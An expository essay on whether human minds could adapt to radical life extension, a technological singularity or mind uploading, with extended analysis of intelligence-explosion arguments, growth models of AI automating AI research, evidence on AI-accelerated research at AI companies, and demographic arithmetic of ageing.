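# Life extension, the technological singularity, and whether human minds could adapt to them

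## The predictions and the objection

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have long connected it with three large changes in human life. The first is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Many of these writers expect it to cause the technological singularity, a period of very fast change that is hard to predict. The second is radical life extension, in which medicine extends healthy life by decades or more by slowing or reversing ageing itself instead of treating one disease at a time. The third is mind uploading, which means moving a person's mind to a machine. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain and not only its outward behaviour. The resulting mind is called an upload.

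There are technical reasons to doubt each prediction. Someone who accepts them all may still raise the adaptation objection, which is that a human mind probably could not live with the result because what it takes in would change too much.

### Where the predictions came from

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is such a task, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

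The word "singularity" has a separate history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 magazine article and then at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. In the paper, Vinge described a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and compared the change to the step from lower animals to humans. He wrote that it might come about through computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain.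 He expected it between 2005 and 2030, and stood by those dates in 2003 notes included in a later reprint, *Technological Singularity* (2013).

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public with the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), puts less weight than Vinge does on a single breakthrough and more on a long trend of accelerating progress. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would hold about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. People would keep up by merging with their machines until no distinction remained between the two. They would also live as long as they wanted, which Kurzweil distinguishes from living forever.

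In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates a loose sense of "singularity" (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a moderate one (Good's intelligence explosion) and a strict mathematical one. He prefers the moderate sense. It is clearer, though, to name the cause and the effect separately, so "technological singularity" here means the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would cause.

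In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a quantity outgrows every finite bound, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks towards zero. An example that Chalmers takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how machines might in principle arrive at one. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are AI programs running on the computers in question. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the total comes to

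2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Physics does not allow this, as Chalmers points out, and Kurzweil too says that growth would remain finite. Nothing in the adaptation objection depends on infinity. A finite change would do, if it were larger than a mind could absorb.

### Two routes to a longer life

AI might lengthen lives by speeding up medical research. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). Life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75 in the twentieth century, and he argued that another doubling, to 150, would be on trend for a compressed twenty-first, according to an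 extract in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*. He was extrapolating and named no treatment. He repeated the prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he said that AI might deliver the doubling within five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

Kurzweil goes further. Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* reports his current forecast that medicine will reach longevity escape velocity around 2032. Medicine would then add to people's remaining life expectancy at least as fast as ageing uses it up. People would still die of accidents, violence and infections, so their lives would be very long and of no fixed length, but not endless.

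Kurzweil described the other route in *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article for a futurist magazine. He argued that medicine can extend life only so far and that real longevity will come when people give up their biological bodies entirely. A mind that existed as software could keep back-up copies, so losing any one machine would not kill it.

The difference between the routes matters a good deal for the adaptation objection. Medicine leaves the brain in the skull, attached to the same eyes, ears and skin, while uploading replaces all those connections. Kurzweil's programme has a middle stage in which microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels feed the brain a complete virtual reality from inside the nervous system. Someone living that way would have a biological brain but receive the same kind of input as an upload.

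### The objection in premises

"Input" here means everything a mind receives, both signals from the senses and the body and information such as speech and text.

1. A human mind works only within a certain range of input.
2. Radical life extension, a singularity or uploading would take its input outside that range.
3. The mind's power to adjust is limited.
4. So the mind would break down, or turn into something no longer human.

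Rahnev (2025), a neuroscientist who believes in uploading, states the opening premise in *Uploading the human mind to a computer*: "the uploaded brain needs the same inputs it always had". Besides the five senses, these include blinking, sensing one's own heartbeat, setting the daily rhythm of sleep and waking, and thousands of other things. Rahnev thinks that even minor distortions could have serious mental consequences.

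Brains have plasticity, the ability to change their connections and responses with experience, but even Kurzweil stresses how limited it is. A skull has room for about a hundred trillion connections between neurons, and he calls biological intelligence effectively fixed in capacity. He says progress will clearly outrun the thinking of unenhanced people one day, but he denies that people will stay unenhanced.

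Vinge saw a problem with this escape. He wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To go on living it would have to grow, and once it had grown enough, it might feel little kinship with the mind it began as. He thus anticipated both outcomes in the conclusion, that a mind fails if it cannot change and becomes something else if it can. Whether the changed mind would still count as human is a separate question.

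The argument has a gap. Every ability to adjust has limits, but it does not follow that any particular change would exceed them, and people adjust to a great deal. Reaching the conclusion requires showing that the change in input would be greater than people could adjust to. This is a quantitative question that intuition mostly cannot settle, though experiments sometimes can. The premise about range is also open to challenge, because somebody designs the input an upload receives. Rahnev accepts that a mind needs its accustomed input and concludes that engineers must supply it.

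### Two readings

People who say that an upload's input would be intolerable may have either of two opposite things in mind.

On one reading, an uploaded mind would lose its sensory input, because a brain copied into a computer has no eyes, skin or stomach and receives nothing unless someone provides substitutes. In *Silicon soul*, the computational neuroscientist Nicolas Rougier (2016) points out that most of the brain deals with sensory information, and cites experiments in which students deprived of most sensation for a few days lost track of their thoughts and began to hallucinate. An upload would therefore need a body to stay sane. Rougier adds that a crude robotic body would alter the mind that used it, since thinking depends on how one perceives and acts. Having a body, real or simulated, through which a mind senses and acts is called embodiment.

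On the other reading, the present *limits* on input would disappear, and the danger is that minds would receive more than they could handle. People now take in the world through a few narrow channels, at a speed set by evolution. Vinge expected future minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows, and even to copy and merge pieces of themselves.

The evidence for one reading does little to support the other. An experiment in a dark, silent room doesn't show what a hundredfold increase in information would do, and a study of overloaded office workers doesn't show what would happen to a mind without a body. The remedies also differ, since an upload that lacks senses needs someone to build them, while one that receives too much information only needs its input reduced.

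### Five changes and three kinds of person

Even these readings are too coarse, because input can change in five ways: there may be less of it, it may be different in kind, there may be more of it at any moment, it may arrive or change faster, or it may go on for longer than any human life so far. Which of these changes a person would face depends on what has happened to them.

| Change in input | Biological person who merely lives longer | Bystander in a singularity | Upload |
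|---|---|---|---|
| Less | No, if treatment keeps the senses healthy | No | Yes, unless someone supplies senses and a body |
| Different | Only as the world around changes | Yes: unfamiliar technology, customs and minds | Yes: artificial or simulated senses |
| More | No | Partly: more information competes for the same eyes and ears | Yes, if designers widen the channels |
| Faster | No | Yes: events outrun human thought | Yes, if it runs faster than a brain |
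| For longer | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, if it keeps running |

The objection is weakest for a person who merely lives longer. An afternoon at the age of 300 need not contain more sights and sounds than one at 30. Only the total over a lifetime would grow, though possibly by a great deal. Kurzweil cites an estimate by the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas that preventing 90 per cent of naturally occurring medical problems would let people live for more than 1,000 years. The remaining worries are memory, repetition and boredom. Molly, a character in an imaginary dialogue by Kurzweil, fears she will die of boredom with so much time on her hands.

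The bystander has an ordinary brain, and perhaps an ordinary lifespan, in a world where machines rapidly surpass people. Chalmers lists four possibilities for people in such a world: extinction, isolation from the machines, inferiority to them, or integration with them. Extinction leaves no mind to adapt, isolation would leave a person's input much as it is, and integration would turn the bystander into an enhanced person or an upload. The objection therefore applies to bystanders mainly under inferiority, which Chalmers suspects may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster than people. The difficulty of adjusting would depend on the pace of the transition. In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours from a "soft takeoff" of decades, perhaps more than a century. In a slow enough transition, much of the adjusting would fall to people who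 had grown up with the change. A bystander's eyes and ears would also carry no more than they do today, although the person would miss a growing share of events. In Kurzweil's dialogue, Molly is offered a machine assistant to deal with the flow of events.

An upload could face all five changes, sometimes in combinations that are easy to overlook. One of the changes is speed, and the speed-up factor is the number of seconds an emulated mind experiences for each second in the outside world. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers and remarked, without giving a reason, that it would "probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At that factor, three weeks outside are more than 57,000 years inside, so the mind may burn out less from the pace than from the length of time. Or it may burn out because it is deprived of company, since the outside world would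 seem almost frozen and input from it would arrive very slowly.

An upload would not have to undergo any of the five changes. If engineers could simulate a body and a town faithfully enough, an upload that lived there for eighty years and ran at the speed of a biological brain would undergo hardly any of them.

The objection grants, at least for the sake of argument, that the predictions come true, and asks whether people could live through them. Whether the predictions are feasible is a separate question, and Rougier treats it separately. A second article, *Why you’ll never be able to upload your brain to the cloud*, supposes the problem of senses and muscles solved and then turns to the difficulty of uploading the brain at all. Rahnev would be shocked to see uploading work within 100 years but thinks it might within 200. He notes that nobody can yet replace a single living neuron with an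 artificial one. That is a reason to expect a long wait, but not to think that an upload would go mad. Similarly, rapid progress in AI brings the predictions closer without making them easier to live with. The two questions partly overlap only in the case of uploading, because Rahnev counts accurate senses among the things an upload needs to work. By that standard, a running but deranged mind would not be a successful upload.

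## Whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion

Good argued in a few lines that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than its maker, or how long each would take to build. If the gains shrink quickly, the total improvement would be modest, and if every machine takes twenty years to build, progress would be too slow to seem like an explosion. Most of the later dispute concerns these two quantities.

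### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in steps, so that sceptics would have to say which one they reject:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If there is, superintelligence will follow soon after, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

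He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also assumes at each step that there is no "defeater", which is anything, such as a war or a ban, that keeps capable systems from using their ability to build better ones.

Chalmers has two arguments for the first step. One is that the brain is a machine that obeys physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate one, and the emulation would act as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. The evolutionary argument is weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence might evolve only a few times in the universe, and any species that evolved it would still look back on a history in which it had evolved. In his reply to 26 commentaries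 on his paper, Chalmers conceded enough of this to rely mainly on the emulation argument.

Another commentator, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, held that designing something cleverer than a human would require a complete theory of the human mind. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution need no such theory, and the way companies now build AI supports him. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that modern systems owe most of their intelligence to one simple and rather opaque process: training a program to predict a very large body of data. He adds that a recent model began to settle, one after another, mathematical questions he and his colleagues had long thought about. The first step needs less defending now than it did in 2010, when Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

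The second step depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because past a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had only just brought humans close to the highest possible level of intelligence, as a sceptic might argue. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to derive a limit from the theory of computation, in which an ordinary computer cannot create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all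 belong to the same class, so a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein without belonging to a more powerful one.

The third step is Good's own, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

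Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to the results. He says the gap between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person would design nothing of importance. This example is suggestive at best, because Turing built on the work of earlier mathematicians, and one such leap does not show that the fortieth generation of machines would make another.

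Drew McDermott, also an AI researcher, raised the same worry in his commentary, arguing that increases that keep shrinking exponentially will approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines every step as at least a certain fixed size. That is correct, but it leaves open whether machines could keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers more or less acknowledges this. He suspects that the prospects for a full explosion depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

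He also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher trains even better teachers, who train better ones in turn, causing a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, presumably because a pupil's brain can take in only so much. An argument like Good's therefore proves little until someone shows that the gains don't shrink with each step.

Even if they do, some abilities might grow much more than others. Machines could become far better at programming without becoming wiser or more skilled at making peace, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Chalmers expects enough abilities to grow together for the result to matter. He thinks an explosion is more likely to fail because people, or the machines themselves, decide not to continue. A similar choice has been under discussion since September 2026, when Amodei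 called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### A model of the returns

Economists have a standard way to work out whether returns diminish too quickly. Let *A* be a measure of how capable an AI system is, and suppose that its rate of growth depends on its present level:

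dA/dt = kA^r

The constant *k* sets the overall pace and *r* sets the shape of the curve. If *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *r* is below 1, the percentage falls as *A* rises. If *r* is above 1, the percentage keeps rising and *A* passes every finite level before some definite date, which is called a mathematical singularity.

A theory of economic growth that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 supplies a value for *r*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. In Jones's theory, ideas accumulate at the rate

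dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice as much, because some repeat each other's work and all of them have to coordinate. With λ = 0.75, doubling the staff raises output by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. The easy ones go first, so the same staff achieve a smaller percentage improvement each year.

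Now let AI do the research. Take *A* to be computational efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI gets out of each unit of computing power, and let *C* be the computing power available. The research labour is then *C* times *A*. Putting that in place of *L* gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which is the *k* of the first equation, and *r* = 1 + λ − β. So *r* exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

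For example, if λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes ideas harder to find, so keeping up the same percentage growth takes about 1.6 times as much labour. But the doubling also doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough, so growth speeds up. If β is 1 instead, keeping up the same growth takes 2.5 times as much labour, but the workforce still only doubles, so growth slows down.

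With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.25. If *k* is 1 per year and *A* starts at 1, *A* reaches infinity in 4 years, which is the integral of A^(−1.25) from 1 to infinity. The curve is A = (1 − t/4)^(−4). With the same λ and β = 1, *r* is 0.75 and the curve is A = (1 + t/4)^4, which stays finite at every time *t*.

| Years from the start | r = 1.25 | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
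| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 256 | 20 | 9.4 |
| 4 | Mathematical singularity | 55 | 16 |
| 10 | None | 22,000 | 150 |

The numbers are for illustration only, but after a year the three curves are still close together and would be hard to tell apart using a year of noisy measurements.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, provides some evidence about the real values of λ and β. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. In Jones's theory, when growth is steady, ideas grow λ/β times as fast as labour. Forethought finds that software has probably improved faster than the effort has grown, which would make λ greater than β and allow an explosion even with a fixed stock of computers. But it measures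 effort by the number of human researchers. The computing power they used for experiments also grew, and if that caused some of the progress, the calculation overstates the researchers' contribution.

The choice of *A* also matters. Ord points out that a model in which efficiency explodes describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but they don't necessarily get cleverer. He treats the model as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on raising its intelligence. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make present kinds of AI good at tasks where nobody can mechanically check the answers.

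### The length of each round

The equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds, designing a model, training it, and using it to help design the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that a mathematical singularity is impossible if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum. Only finitely many rounds then fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* stays finite at every date, however large the gains become.

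By his theorem, a mathematical singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so there is no mathematical singularity, even if every round multiplies *A* by an enormous and growing factor. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, and there is a mathematical singularity even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

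In Yudkowsky's argument, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. This meets both conditions, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published the same argument in 1985.

Suppose, though, that a round can never take less than three months, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips. The first four rounds take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. Computers are 16 times as fast as at the start after three years and nine months, 32 times as fast after four years, and 512 times as fast after five. There is no mathematical singularity, because speed grows only exponentially from the fourth round on, but it multiplies by 16 every year, compared with about 1.4 a year during the first round.

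Ord thinks there is very likely a limit to how short each round of AI improving AI can get. Some of the loops through which AI could improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Designing a better way to train a model takes months. A few loops take seconds, as when a program rewrites the software that surrounds a model, but they change so little of the system that the gains would soon run out. He sketches a plausible course in which growth is exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI takes over and shortens the rounds. Growth settles into a much faster exponential when the rounds can get no shorter, and levels off when it reaches a limit of hardware, data or method.

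This makes infinite growth less likely, but change could still be very fast. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring what had been a decade of progress. For people with unenhanced brains, that speed would matter far more than whether the curve had a vertical asymptote.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), an economics working paper, extends the model from AI research to the wider economy. It links several research sectors, so that progress and automation in one make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Software research could therefore set off an explosion with help from other sectors, even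 if it could not do so alone.

Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress, and it reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. They assume that AI does all software research, which is a large assumption, and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, which is modest. If Ord is right about rounds, the date when the simulated curve becomes vertical is only the point at which the model is no longer accurate.

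### Signs of a speed-up

The most detailed outside look at this feedback loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to data on unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen people. Their conclusions appear at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines the results of many standard tests, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the speed-up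 did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those with the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had replied in haste and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company to the same degree.

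The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. Readers cannot investigate much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said the exact amount was hard to determine.

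Anthropic's jump in the pace of progress in late 2025 may instead have come from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, notes that OpenAI's progress on a similar index also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced its reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that jump. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lends this explanation some support. It found acceleration on three of four measures, and on those three, two straight lines fitted the data best, a shallow one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models.

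METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. The disagreement matters because a new training method increases the pace once, whereas a feedback loop would keep increasing it. One doubling at one company is consistent with either explanation, and a few more generations of models should help show which is right.

Data on AI's current share of the research are more direct evidence about the feedback loop. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that, if the trend continues, the company's model Claude would lead its research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low,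 but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's data come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company tracks "log-perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on its own computer code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

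OpenAI attributes what looks like the start of an explosion mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only to a smaller extent to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary human research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set was small. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage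 in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

Such gains may be less useful in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that standard tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on the messy tasks of real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. If this holds for research too, the feedback loop is weaker than the test scores suggest. Naam does not dispute that AI is improving, so there would still be a loop.

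### Experiments, training runs and everything except coding

Testing ideas about AI takes computing power, so a hundred times as many researchers with the same computers would spend most of their time waiting to run tests. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, quadrupling the labour without adding computers only about doubles progress, and even the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would increase progress less than fourfold.

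Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. When he counts that increase separately, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration drops from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. This does not contradict METR's finding about training, because experiments are a separate use of computers. But it suggests that the speed-up might have been considerably smaller if Anthropic had been unable to get more computers.

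In the growth model, the 0.55 takes the place of λ, so with a fixed stock of computers an explosion would require β to be below 0.55. Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments cheaper. If the cost of experiments fell in full proportion to algorithmic improvements, the effective supply of experiments would grow along with the supply of labour. The two exponents would then add up to 1, and any β below 1 would be enough for an explosion. But the formula may overstate the potential for acceleration, because it lets extra labour substitute for computers without limit. If research needs some minimum of computing that labour cannot replace, a fixed stock of computers would eventually halt the acceleration.

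Training a new generation of models can also take months. Forethought gives a similar answer here, that more efficient algorithms shorten training runs. But the more of an efficiency gain a company uses to shorten training, the less it can use to train a better model, so shorter rounds bring smaller gains per round. Ord's lower limit on the generation time is a general form of this problem, and Forethought's reply delays reaching that limit but doesn't remove it.

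Researchers also do work other than coding, such as choosing problems, interpreting results and persuading colleagues. If coding takes up half of the working day and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher gets twice as much done, and no further improvement in coding will help. If coding takes up 80 per cent of the day, the limit is five times as much. This is one reason why a company can gain much less overall than it gains on individual tasks.

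One reply is that AI will take over the other tasks too. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads from task to task quickly enough. At Anthropic, it had not spread to every task by October 2026. McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR also found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the following twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its latest view.

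All these replies concern software research, where experiments are computations that better software can speed up. They apply much less to fields where researchers have to wait for cells to grow or patients to age.

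## Whether AI could greatly lengthen human life

A treatment against ageing has to be shown to work in people, who will age at their usual pace however fast the researchers' software becomes. AI could still speed up medicine a great deal. How much it lengthens life matters to the objection that human minds could not adapt, because a life of 110 years would contain little that today's oldest people have not experienced, while nobody has experienced a life of 1,000 years.

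### Four measures of a longer life

Life expectancy is the average number of further years that people of a given age would live if death rates stayed as they are now. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that any human reaches. The Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122 years and 164 days, holds the record, according to NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years*. Healthy lifespan counts only the years without serious illness. According to World Health Organization figures in DNA India's *How long can you live?*, people worldwide live about 73 years on average, about 63 of them in good health. Longevity escape velocity is a rate of progress, so a population could in principle reach it while its oldest member was only 100.

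Life expectancy, maximum lifespan and years of good health can change separately. A vaccine that saves infants raises life expectancy but not maximum lifespan. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the ageing researcher William Mair notes that average life expectancy rose in the longest-lived countries between 1990 and 2019 but maximum lifespan did not. Medicine can also keep sick people alive without making them well. Blagosklonny (2021) argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that treating diseases one at a time does this, lengthening the period of illness. Slowing ageing should increase all three measures, as a restricted diet and the drug rapamycin do in animals.

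### Why curing diseases adds so few years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described a regularity in death rates that still holds fairly well between the ages of about 30 and 90. An adult's risk of dying within the year doubles about every 8 years. If *h*(*x*) is the yearly risk at age *x*, then

h(x) = h(60) × 2^((x − 60)/8)

A man with a 1 per cent risk at 60 has a 2 per cent risk at 68, 4 per cent at 76, 8 per cent at 84 and 16 per cent at 92.

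Now suppose that medicine halves the risk of death at every age. A man of 68 then has the risk that a man of 60 used to have, and the same 8-year shift applies at every other age, so people live about 8 years longer. Each further halving adds another 8 years. Adding 64 years therefore takes eight halvings, which cut the risk at every age to 1/256 of what it was. In general, dividing the risk by *k* adds 8 × log₂ *k* years.

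| Change from the age of 30 onwards | Years added to a typical life |
|---|---|
| Remove a quarter of the risk at every age | 3 |
| Halve the risk at every age | 8 |
| Remove nine-tenths of the risk at every age | 27 |
| Cut the risk at every age 256-fold | 64 |
| Make the risk double every 16 years instead of every 8 | 35 |

If one disease caused a quarter of all deaths at every age, a perfect cure would add only about three years, because the people it saved would soon die of something else. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, S. Jay Olshansky, who has studied life expectancy for decades, compares this to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, with diseases as the moles that pop up in greater numbers and at shorter intervals as people age.

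The last line of the table instead shows the effect of slowing the rate at which the risk doubles. If the risk is 1 per cent at 60, this would raise the typical age at death from about 81 to about 116. Medicine would have to cut the risk at every age about twentyfold to add as many years. This is the main reason people who hope for radical life extension want to treat ageing itself.

If the risk of dying stopped rising with age, people would live much longer still. Bostrom assumes a constant yearly risk of 0.07 per cent, about that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. The average remaining life is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, as NDTV reports. Half of these people would die within about 990 years, mostly of accidents, violence and the illnesses that kill the young today. Freitas's estimate of more than 1,000 years, which Kurzweil cites, needs a similar assumption.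 Preventing 90 per cent of medical problems would add only about 27 years unless it also stopped the risk from doubling with age.

So far medicine has delayed the decline of old age without slowing it. Vaupel found in *Biodemography of human ageing* that old age now begins about a decade later than it used to, because people reach it in better health. Once it begins, they seem to deteriorate at the same rate as before.

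### Escape velocity in a life table

According to 24tv.ua's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, men of 60 have an average of 21.79 years left and men of 61 have 21.04 in the US Social Security Administration's life table. A man who lives from 60 to 61 therefore loses 0.75 years of remaining life expectancy, and medicine would have to add that much within the year to prevent the decline. The loss is less than a full year because the average for men of 60 includes the roughly 1.2 per cent who die before they are 61.

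A man whose remaining life expectancy is 21.79 years loses 0.75 years of it over the next year, so medicine would have to restore nine months in that year to keep it constant. A woman's expectancy at the same age falls from 24.73 to 23.90 years, so she would need ten months. Medicine would then have to restore about as much again in each following year. A single very good treatment would raise remaining life expectancy once, and then it would start falling again.

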